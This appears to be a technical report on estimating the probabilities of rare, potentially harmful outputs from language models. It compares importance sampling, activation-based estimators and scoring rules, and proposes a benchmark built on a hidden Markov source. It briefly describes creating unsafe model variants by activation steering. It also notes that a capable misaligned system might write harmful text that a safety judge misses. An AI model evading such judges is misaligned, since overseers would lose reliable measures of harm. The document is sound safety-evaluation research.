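When the event concerns the model's own text, importance sampling needs a second model that produces the event more often. Angell and colleagues sample responses from unsafe versions of the target model and reweight them. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

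Yang and colleagues train the second model with a method they call *Iterative Unalignment*. The model starts as a copy of the original, and each training step raises a *surrogate*, a smooth quantity that tends to increase with the event's probability. For the event that a given token appears, the surrogate is the token's average log probability. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the program strengthens this penalty whenever the importance weights become too uneven. After training, the program samples from the copy and weights each string by p_M(x)/q(x).

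They tested it on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were off by at most a factor of about 16. In the same paper's tests, Dorman and colleagues' method, a random walk over complete texts, found no hits for events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

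Liu and colleagues' *weighted ensemble* method samples only from the original model. It generates N partial texts together, each with a weight that is its share of the total probability. At checkpoints it sorts the texts into bins by how promising they look, then resamples within each bin so that every bin holds about the same number of texts. It copies a rare but promising text many times and splits that text's weight among the copies, so the estimate stays unbiased however the bins are chosen.

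The two-state example shows why this works when progress is easy to recognise. The event is that tokens 2 to 8 are all x. The estimator uses 14,336 partial texts and two bins, one for texts with only x's from token 2 onwards and one for the rest. After token 2, about 29 texts are in the first bin. Resampling turns these into 7,168, of which about 717 produce another x, and the process repeats up to token 8. The final error is about 21% for a model that matches the source, where the true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁹. The error is still only about 30% for the model that gives another x a probability of 0.01 after three or more x's, where the true probability is 2 × 10⁻¹³.

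Estimators do less well on real events. On a story-writing prompt with an event probability of about 10⁻⁵, the best version of Liu and colleagues' method was only 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Binning at random made it five times less efficient. They also ran two rival methods, one of them Angell and colleagues'. Estimates from these varied so much between the 40 runs that the same formula gives efficiencies of about 0.6 and 0.5, meaning that plain sampling with the same number of samples would have had less variance than either.

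### What the estimators need from a tractable source

Wu and Hilton sampled tokens independently in all eight of their input distributions, but they suggested using a generative model instead. A hidden Markov model is convenient because its tokens depend on each other and its probabilities are still computable.

MHIS needs the ratio p(x′)/p(x), and the forward algorithm computes both terms. In the two-state example, "aaaa" has probability 0.646 and "axaa" has 0.00104, so changing the second token to x multiplies the probability by 0.0016. Changing the third token as well gives "axxa", with probability 0.000126, a further factor of 0.12. The second factor is 75 times larger than the first because an x means the source is already in the alarm state, a dependence that a table of separate token frequencies would not capture.

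The forward numbers up to position i−1 and the backward numbers from position i+1 give the probability of every possible replacement at position i with a few multiplications, so there is no need to recompute the whole string at every step.

One-token changes can fail on sources with many structural zeros. If the only possible strings were "abab…" and "baba…", changing any one token would produce an impossible string, so the walk would never move. The program would then have to propose changing several tokens at once.

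ITGIS needs a bigger change, because its formula multiplies separate token probabilities. The simplest repair keeps independent proposals and puts the exact p_S(x) in the numerator of the weight. The estimate is then correct on average, but most proposed inputs will be unlike anything the source produces. A better method is to tilt the source itself:

q(x) = p_S(x) × Π_i exp(g_i(x_i)/T) / Z

This proposal distribution is still a hidden Markov model, but its emission weights now vary with position. The forward algorithm computes its normalizing constant Z, a backward pass allows exact sampling, and each sampled input's importance weight is Z / Π_i exp(g_i(x_i)/T). When tokens are independent, the method reduces to ordinary ITGIS.

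For example, suppose the gradients favour x by a factor of 20 at positions 2 and 3 of the two-state source. The tilted source then produces x at both positions in 6.9% of draws, while independent proposals with the same frequency of x at each position would do so in 1.2%. This version of ITGIS was derived for this report and appears to have no published test.

The activation methods need only samples from the input distribution, so they run on a hidden Markov source without modification, but their assumptions may not hold. A small model trained on a simple source may have activations that cluster around a few points or trace out a fractal, as in Shai and colleagues' experiments, and a smooth distribution would fit those activations badly.

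All the random-input methods also need a source with suitable targets. The two-state source has none, since its ideal predictor always outputs a. One could add a fourth token, d, which the source emits with probability 0.9 immediately after five x's in a row. The ideal predictor would then output d on about four in ten million inputs of 30 tokens. About 325 of ten million 100-token training strings would contain a run of five x's, so the model would have some chance to learn the rule.

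The trained model might also answer d after other inputs, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The source's exact sampler can help find how often the model answers d after five x's, but the other cases still require brute-force sampling. At this probability, 2³² samples would give about 1,700 hits and a relative error of 2.4%.

### From one token to several

MHIS is the easiest estimator to extend to multi-token events. The extension replaces the input distribution with the model's own distribution over texts, p_M(x), which can be computed for a given text in one pass of the transformer. It also replaces the target's logit with a measure of progress toward the event, such as the number of "x"s in a row. The result closely resembles Dorman and colleagues' sampler.

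QLD and GA-AMLS cannot be extended this directly, because they construct artificial activations that correspond to no actual text. After the model outputs x, there is no text to append it to, so the next activation cannot be computed. A workaround is to break the event's probability into factors: the probability of the first x, of the second given the first, and so on. The program would collect real texts that had reached each stage and use their activations to estimate the next factor. It would also have to average the probability of x instead of counting how often x ranks first, because sampled text can include tokens that never rank first.

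### Two scoring rules

Wu and Hilton score estimates with the *Itakura–Saito loss*. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The score is zero when the estimate is exact and depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so a tenfold underestimate scores the same at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. An estimate ten times too low scores 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70, and one ten times too high scores 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. An estimate a thousand times too low scores 992, and one a thousand times too high scores 5.9. The rule suits someone who considers missing a danger worse than raising a false alarm.

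An estimate of zero scores infinity. This is a serious problem for ITGIS and MHIS, which return zero whenever their search finds no triggering input. Wu and Hilton dealt with it by calibration. For each method, model and input distribution, they fitted a curve that replaces each estimate p̂ with

a p̂ᶜ + b

An estimate of zero becomes b, and the other two parameters adjust for estimates that are consistently too high or too low. For each token scored, the parameters were chosen to minimise the loss on the other tokens.

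Leaving out that token keeps its true probability out of the fit, but the fit still uses the true probabilities of the other rare tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those in practice. A fairer calibration would use only events common enough that plain sampling can estimate their probabilities.

Their alternative is the *shifted-power Bregman loss*:

B(p, p̂) = ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from p to p̂

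The average over events gives each one a weight of p^(α−2−γ). The exponent α sets the balance between underestimates and overestimates, γ optionally gives rarer events more weight, and the small shift ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero. With γ = 0 and no shift, α = 2 is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5 the rule is symmetric, and an estimate wrong by a factor m in either direction scores

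2√m + 2/√m − 4

which is 2.96 for a tenfold error.

The shift makes the penalty for a zero estimate finite, but the penalty is larger when the true probability is higher. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu use at α = 1.5, the penalty is about 30 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,380 when it is 10⁻⁵. At α = 2, the penalties are about 3,000 and 30 million. If a method often returns zero, its average score therefore mostly reflects how many of the less rare tokens it estimated as zero.

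Yang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the *quantile log error*: 95% of repeated estimates fall within that many orders of magnitude of the true probability. They prefer it to the relative squared error, (p̂/p − 1)², which can't exceed 1 for an underestimate but is 9,801 for an estimate a hundred times too high. A method that always returned zero would therefore have a lower squared error than one that was occasionally far too high.

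### How the rankings change

In Wu and Hilton's tests, with about 2¹⁶ model calls per estimate, both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD and the Gaussian baseline after calibration, and all four beat plain sampling.

Parulekar and Liu used the same models and reference values but scored the raw estimates. They also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results. The table gives average losses over the eight input distributions, with γ = 0.

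| Estimator | Layers | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1 / 2 / 4 | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 1 / 2 / 4 | 225 / 443 / 707 | 83,800 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| QLD | 1 / 2 / 4 | 67 / 54 / 47 | 7.9 / 2,017 / 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 1 / 2 / 4 | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

Without calibration, the importance-sampling methods drop from best to worst, largely because of their estimates of zero. Of the other two methods, GA-AMLS has the lower loss under the symmetric rule, though they nearly tie on the two-layer model. QLD does better at α = 2 because it tends to overestimate, which that rule penalizes lightly. Both rankings are valid, since the two rules weight errors differently.

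All the raw scores are poor in absolute terms. On the one-layer model, GA-AMLS's average score of 17 is what a method would get if every estimate were off by a factor of about 110, and QLD's 67 corresponds to a factor of nearly 1,300. A few very large errors can dominate these averages.

If the true probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, guessing 10⁻⁷ for every token scores about 4.6 at α = 1.5, and guessing 10⁻⁶ scores about 2.4 at α = 2. The lowest averages that any method reached, on any model and input distribution, were 6.2 at α = 1.5 and 3.1 at α = 2. The comparison unfairly favors the constant guesses, because they were chosen using the range the tokens came from. Still, any benchmark should report how well a constant guess does, and should cover a wide enough range of probabilities that a constant guess does badly.

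The methods also used different amounts of computing, so the results don't show which is best for a given amount. GA-AMLS started from the same 2¹⁶ stored activations but needed 800 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations per token as QLD. On the two-layer model it took 408 seconds per token, compared with 1.3 for QLD, 72 for ITGIS and 132 for MHIS.

### The cost of the wrong reference

Suppose an event, like the run of seven x's in the earlier example, has probability 2 × 10⁻⁹ under the source but 2 × 10⁻¹³ under the trained model. The table shows the Itakura–Saito losses of four estimates against each of these probabilities.

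| Estimate | Against p_M(E) | Against p_S(E) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻¹³ (exact for the model) | 0 | 9,990 |
| 2 × 10⁻¹² (ten times too high) | 1.40 | 992 |
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ (ten times too low) | 6.70 | 99,987 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ (the source's value) | 8.21 | 0 |

A perfect estimator of the model scores 9,990 against the source, while one that returns the source's value regardless of the model scores zero. Averaging over many events doesn't fix this. If only this event in a 100-event benchmark has the wrong reference, the perfect estimator averages about 100. An estimator that is ten times too high on every event averages about 11 and appears far better.

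Scoring against the source distorts the result less when the model makes the event too common. For the model that gets stuck repeating x, a run of at least seven x's within the first eight tokens has probability 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁹ under the source. A perfect estimate of the model's probability then scores 8.1 against the source, because the rule penalizes estimates above the reference only lightly. The symmetric rule with α = 1.5 gives the perfect estimator about 196 in the first case and 186 in this one.

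### A proposed protocol

No published benchmark appears to score rare-event estimators on models like these, but at least three papers compare models with the forward algorithm, which computes exact probabilities for hidden Markov models. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) trained a 2.68-million-parameter transformer on a hidden Markov model and compared the entropy of its predictions with the exact value. The average difference was 0.000075 bits for texts of up to 20 tokens, the length used in training, but 0.029 bits at 50 tokens. *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation* (2025) compared a transformer's likelihoods with the forward algorithm's on 11 hidden Markov datasets to check that training had worked. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) used the forward algorithm as a benchmark for the predictions of existing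 language models.

The following protocol is therefore a proposal. It uses the two-state source and sampled text, with these events:

| Event | p_S(E) | Use |
|---|---|---|
| x's in tokens 2–4 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Tuning |
| x's in tokens 2–6 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Tuning |
| x's in tokens 2–8 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Test |
| x's in tokens 2–10 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Test |
| "xbxbx" in tokens 2–6 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | Test |
| "xbxbxbx" in tokens 2–8 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | Test |
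| "xbxbxbxbx" in tokens 2–10 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Test |
| Seven x's in a row anywhere in 100 tokens | 3.25 × 10⁻⁷ | Test |

Developers may tune and calibrate their methods only on the first two events. The alternating patterns test whether a method works on anything other than runs. Each added "bx" multiplies the source probability by 0.0151, so these patterns cover about the same range of rarity as the runs.

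The first set of models has at least five transformers that differ only in their random seeds, trained on texts of 100 tokens so that no event lies beyond the training length. The second set has another five, trained on a source where the probability of another x is 0.01 after three or more x's in a row. Estimators that only extend the pattern of short runs should do well on the first set and badly on the second.

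For every model and event, a benchmark should publish the source probability p_S(E), the model probability p_M(E) and the logarithm of their ratio, and it should score estimates only against p_M(E). Three runs of the transformer give the exact p_M(E) for each event at fixed positions. Importance sampling from the conditional source estimates p_M(E) for the other event, and the benchmark should report the error of that estimate.

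**Access.** An estimator may use the trained model, a test for whether a finished text is in the event, and a progress score that is the same for all methods, such as the number of pattern tokens matched so far. It may not use the source's states, probabilities or conditional sampler, because it could then repeat the reference calculation. Methods for random inputs are an exception because they need the input distribution. For them, the protocol would use the version of the source with the extra token d. A method also may not read the pattern and compute the answer directly. This rule is artificial, but without it the fixed-position events would be trivial.

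An estimator's compute budget should count every token that the transformer processes, including those used to train a second model or to search for a good setting, and should count gradients as extra compute. A budget equivalent to 2¹⁶ complete texts would be similar to Wu and Hilton's. Plain sampling should get the same budget. For the run of x's in tokens 2 to 8, its expected number of hits would be about 0.0001.

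**Scores.** A single run can't separate bad luck from bias, so each estimator needs at least 100 runs on every model and event. Yang and colleagues' evaluation budget allows 500 repetitions at 128 samples each. The scores to report are the median log-ratio error, the 95% quantile log error and the share of zeros, plus the Itakura–Saito loss for comparison with earlier work. The baselines are a constant guess and p_S(E) itself, scored in the same way. If p_S(E) beats every estimator on the second set of models as well as the first, the transformers match their sources too closely for this test to show whether an estimator can detect where they differ.

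Pattern length and rarity still vary together within each family of events. To separate them, one could train another set of models on the earlier variant of the source that enters the alarm state a hundred times less often.

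## How far results would carry over to ordinary language models

An estimator that did well on these small models would be interesting mainly as a candidate for use on models trained on natural text. To expect it to do well there too, one has to assume that rare events arise in a similar way in both kinds of model, that the networks' internal activations have similar statistics, that the method still works with a larger vocabulary and longer texts, and that a program can recognise the event.

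### Gradual and sudden rarity

In the two-state example, a run of seven x's takes one very unlikely step and six moderately unlikely ones. A search can keep the texts with one x, then those with two, and so on.

Some rare behaviour in real models is graded in the same way. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often random prompts lead a model to write extremely long or repetitive answers. For long answers, the method draws prompts from a fixed distribution, keeps those that produce the longest answers, changes them slightly at random, and raises the required length in steps. It needed as few as 200 model calls and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals. The random prompts are unlike real users' prompts, so Eshra and colleagues don't treat the results as estimates of how often the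 behaviour occurs in deployment.

Most harmful behaviour has no such scale. As Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *PosteriorBench*, an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't, so their benchmark gives each method only a yes-or-no label for each response. They sampled Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small chat model, for 50 million short responses to each of 20 real user prompts. They used simple text patterns to define seven behaviours, such as using a swear word or a Chinese character. Each of the 21 tasks pairs one behaviour with one prompt, and a method must build a sampler that produces the behaviour often, with outputs that still resemble the model's own rare responses. No training method from earlier work clearly beat fine-tuning the model on examples found by plain sampling. Methods usually did worst on the tasks with the rarest behaviour, where they found few examples to learn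 from.

Repeating each test in the proposed protocol without the progress score would represent yes-or-no behaviour. A method that relies on visible progress would then have only a pass-or-fail check on finished texts, which would make it equivalent to plain sampling. The chance of finding even one run of seven x's in tokens 2 to 8 among 65,536 sampled texts would be about 1 in 7,600. Dorman and colleagues likewise advise that properties that are almost always absent first need a smoothly varying substitute.

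A single very unlikely step can be easy to measure. If a model starts its text with a special token with probability 10⁻⁸, we can read that probability from one run of the model. Measurement is much harder when the unlikely step is an ordinary-looking word whose consequences appear hundreds of tokens later, because nothing shows at the time that the step has made the rare output more likely.

### When examples are infeasible to find

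Wu and Hilton describe an extreme case in which a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find an input that gives a particular output. But estimating that output's probability is easy, because treating the hash as a random 256-bit number gives 2⁻²⁵⁶.

The same applies to less rare events. Suppose the event is that the first 30 bits of the hash are all zero. Its probability should be about 2⁻³⁰, or 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and this estimate requires no model calls. A search with 2¹⁶ model calls has about one chance in 16,000 of finding an example, and importance sampling does no better, since nothing about an input shows whether it is close to success.

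The assumption behind that estimate could be wrong for a particular set of inputs. If the inputs come from a list of a million equally likely strings, the true probability is almost certainly zero, and if it isn't zero, it is at least 10⁻⁶. With 2⁶⁴ equally likely inputs, the true value should be within about 0.001% of 2⁻³⁰.

Exactly solvable sources can't fully reproduce the case where examples of the event are hard to find. The calculation that gives p_S(E) also gives a way to sample strings in the event, so anyone who knows the source can always find examples easily. Search could still be difficult for an estimator that isn't allowed to use the source, but a benchmark built on such sources will tend to favour methods that search. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolating from activations because it might work where search fails.

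### A rare mode planted in the source

Planting a rare mode in the source might make the test harder. Suppose that with probability 10⁻⁸ the two-state source emits an ordinary first token and then only x's for the rest of a 100-token text. The source probability that tokens 2 to 100 are all x is then 10⁻⁸, compared with 2 × 10⁻¹⁰¹ without the mode.

The trained model would probably not learn this mode. A training set of ten million strings has a 90% chance of containing no example of it and a 9% chance of containing exactly one. With no example, a model that had learned everything else perfectly would give the event a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰¹, and its loss would be only about 2 × 10⁻⁶ nats per string above the minimum. With one example, a model that memorised it at its observed frequency would make the event ten times too common.

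Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that ordinary training may never sample a dangerous event, and that the resulting model may therefore not account for it.

To plant the mode in the model as well as in the source, researchers would have to oversample it and train the model on the source's full next-token distributions. After x's in tokens 2 to 8, for example, the correct probability of another x is 0.85, not 0.1. Running the transformer three times would then show how well it had learned the mode. This would be a severe test for estimators that extrapolate from short runs, since the ordinary rule's estimate is about 10⁹³ times too low. No published study appears to have tried it.

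Rare behaviour in chat models often has a different origin. Dorman and colleagues note that a freshly trained model may produce undesirable text quite often, and that later safety training makes that text rare. The network can retain the ability to produce it. Angell and colleagues use this to build unsafe versions of a model. They calculate the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless examples, then add a multiple of that difference to its activations as it writes.

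A small-scale imitation would be to train a transformer on the two-state source, then continue training it on the variant that enters the alarm state a hundred times less often. The model from before the second stage could serve as the unsafe version. This too appears untested, but a pattern that training has made rare would probably be closer to the rare behaviour that concerns safety researchers than one that was always rare.

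### Vocabulary, length and prompts

The two-state example has a vocabulary of three tokens, whereas Wu and Hilton's small models have 48,262. If an event leaves two tokens free, an exact calculation needs 9 prefixes with the smaller vocabulary and 2.3 billion with the larger. Estimation is also harder in ordinary language models because a harmful answer can be worded in many ways, and a sampler has to cover the likely ones. In one of Xun and colleagues' tests, the event was a swear word in the explanation of an idiom. A steered model produced the word but surrounded it with gibberish that the original model would almost never write, so an estimate based on such samples misses most of the event's probability.

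Length is a separate problem for importance sampling, because small differences between the proposal and the model accumulate. With a difference of 0.01 nats per token, the earlier formula gives 640 samples for a 10% error on 100-token texts, but about 6 × 10¹⁹ on 2,048-token texts. A method that passes every test on short texts could therefore still be useless on long ones. Angell and colleagues reduce the mismatch by letting the unsafe version write only the first part of a response and the original model write the rest, so the later tokens cancel from the weights. When Xun and colleagues combined samplers with the original model in a similar way, every sampler they tried came closer to the model's own rare responses.

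Ordinary models also respond to prompts, which the two-state source doesn't have. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore say little about the next. The more useful quantity is the spread of probabilities across requests. If a fraction F of requests have a probability of harm below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is

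1 − Fⁿ

With F = 0.999 and a thousand requests, this is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. A test on one fixed source wouldn't show whether an estimator is reliable enough across prompts for this use.

### Activations in random and trained networks

Estimators that extrapolate from internal activations may work poorly on a small transformer whose activations cluster around a few points. In a very wide network with random weights, by contrast, the signals entering each layer are close to normally distributed, which makes them easier to describe mathematically.

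Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used this fact to estimate the outputs of multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a fixed nonlinear function. Their method starts with the distribution of the random inputs and approximates the means, variances and higher-order *cumulants* (which measure departures from a normal distribution) layer by layer, without running the network on any input.

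Averages over 2³⁴ (17 billion) random inputs served as the reference for checking the results. For networks 256 neurons wide, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as plain sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, its most elaborate version did worse than sampling. A rare-event test on networks with four hidden layers estimated the probability that a final value exceeded a threshold. Using about as much computing as 5,700 samples, the method kept its relative error below 30% down to probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶, where that many plain samples would produce 0.01 hits on average.

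These results hold for random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes random networks as a first step, before researchers would work out how to adapt the methods to each step of training. In the challenge, contestants must estimate a random network's average outputs within a computing limit. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, set that limit at about 1/15,000 of the computation used to produce the reference values and increased the networks' depth from 8 layers to 32 (*Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026).

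ARC expects the best algorithms to avoid sampling altogether, but the early evidence is mixed. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran each network on a fixed, carefully chosen set of inputs and scored 4.2 times better than a random-sampling baseline on a measure that combines error and computation. The second phase of ARC's contest, which closed on 17 October 2026, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). Partway through, a contestant using cumulants was in about tenth place (504aldo, *Everything we tried*). The contest concerns averages, so even a clear winner might estimate the probabilities of rare events poorly.

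Even tiny trained networks are difficult to analyze. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 error in 13,000 | Far more efficient than sampling |
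| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not yet competitive with sampling |

For the 10-parameter network, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the network is linear, then calculated how much of the input space lies on the wrong side of its decision boundary. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this approach soon stops working as networks get deeper. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match plain sampling on the 432-parameter network.

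Transformers trained on a known source could connect these two lines of work, because they are trained networks with reference values for very rare events. Training increasingly wide transformers on the same source would show whether an activation method gets better or worse as the network grows.

### Events that only a judge can recognise

A program can recognise seven x's without ever making a mistake, but no such program exists for harmful text. For buggy code, Wu and Hilton suggest asking GPT-4 whether the model's output contains bugs and defining the event as GPT-4 ending its answer with "YES". This defines the event precisely, but GPT-4's answer can be wrong about whether the code has bugs.

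When harm is rare, the probability that a judge flags a response can be much higher than the probability that the response is harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, and the true probability of harm is 10⁻⁶, it flags a response with probability of about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. Even a perfect estimate of that probability is about a hundred times too high as an estimate of actual harm. A method that searches for flagged text may also find the judge's errors more easily than real harm. Angell and colleagues also mention that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might produce harmful text that the judge misses.

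Xun and colleagues tested two behaviours that required a judge: encouraging suicide and claiming to have a physical body. Every method did worse on these than on the pattern-based events, although their probabilities, 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 8.6 × 10⁻⁴, were far from the lowest in the benchmark. This was partly because the responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long, compared with 50 for the others. Encouraging suicide was also hard to elicit, since an explicit instruction to do it produced the behaviour in fewer than 10% of responses in every run.

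### Other ways of obtaining reference values

More realistic tests have less reliable reference values. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests for which no sample was harmful. A request whose true probability of a harmful response is 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference value is at least ten times too high. The comparison is informative for probabilities of 10⁻³ and above, but it can't confirm an estimate like 5 × 10⁻¹².

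Dorman and colleagues went further into the tails with an 8-million-parameter story model. They repeatedly cut a story, regenerated the rest, and accepted or rejected the result in a way that favoured extreme values. By combining many such runs, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could reach with the same number of generated tokens. They checked the far tail only internally, by doubling the length of the runs. Some tail estimates changed by nearly their own size, so they consider them likely to have the right order of magnitude.

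One of their most unreadable stories repeats the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, and the model gives such text a high probability. This resembles the behavior of the hypothetical transformer that gets stuck repeating x, which suggests that the two-state example can represent at least one real kind of failure.

| Reference | Exactness | Trained network? | Kind of event | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
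| Exactly solvable source | Exact at fixed positions, otherwise a small sampling error | Yes, small | Text patterns of any rarity | Artificial text |
| Brute-force sampling by Wu and Hilton | Error of 0.5% at 10⁻⁵ and 48% at 10⁻⁹ | Yes, 1 to 4 layers | One top-ranked token | Small language models, random inputs |
| Xun and colleagues | Error below 5% down to 10⁻⁵ | Yes, 0.8 billion parameters | Text patterns | Chat model, real prompts |
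| AlgZoo | Nearly exact for the smallest network studied | Yes, 8 to 1,408 parameters | Wrong answers | No language |
| Wu and colleagues | 17 billion samples | No | Output above a threshold | No language |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge | Large samples | No | None, only averages | No language |
| Angell and colleagues | Error of 32% at 10⁻³ and 100% at 10⁻⁴ | Yes, chat models | Judge's verdict of harm | Harmful requests to real models |
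| Dorman and colleagues | 4.2 million samples, internal checks beyond that | Yes, 8 million parameters | Readability and text probability | Children's stories |

Only the exactly solvable source provides both a trained network and accurate reference values far below 10⁻⁹. Comparing an estimate with an exact p_M(E) will reveal a thousandfold underestimate at a probability of 10⁻¹², which brute-force sampling will never detect.

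### Why failure is stronger evidence than success

Suppose that 95% of the methods that work on large models would pass a test on small ones, and that 60% of those that don't would also pass, because the small problems are easier. These percentages are invented to illustrate why failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it. For a method with an even chance of working on large models, passing raises that chance to 61%, while failing lowers it to 11%.

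Xun and colleagues similarly think that a method that does badly on the simple events in their benchmark is unlikely to work well in general, though it might still do well on particular behaviours. The same reasoning applies to a search method that can't find seven x's in a three-token language even with a progress score.

Failure on a small model is weaker evidence against methods that rely on networks being wide. The method of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues becomes more accurate as networks get wider, and tracking more cumulants can make it less accurate in narrow ones. A poor result on a tiny transformer could therefore be due more to the transformer's size than to a fault in the method.

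There is a little direct evidence on whether results carry over between models. Xun and colleagues repeated some of their tests on two models with around 30 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as the small model used first. The same rule for choosing among prompts worked best, and combining samplers with the original model still helped. But steering, which had done worse than a plain instruction on the small model, did better on one of the large ones. The tests there happened to use events on which steering had always worked, so the ranking depended on the choice of events.

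One could use the same approach to check whether results from solvable sources carry over, by running a set of estimators on both the two-state models and Xun and colleagues' events and comparing the estimators' rankings. Their published responses include at least 500 examples for each of 108 combinations of prompt and behaviour. This is enough for a useful comparison, but only at probabilities of about 10⁻⁵ and above.
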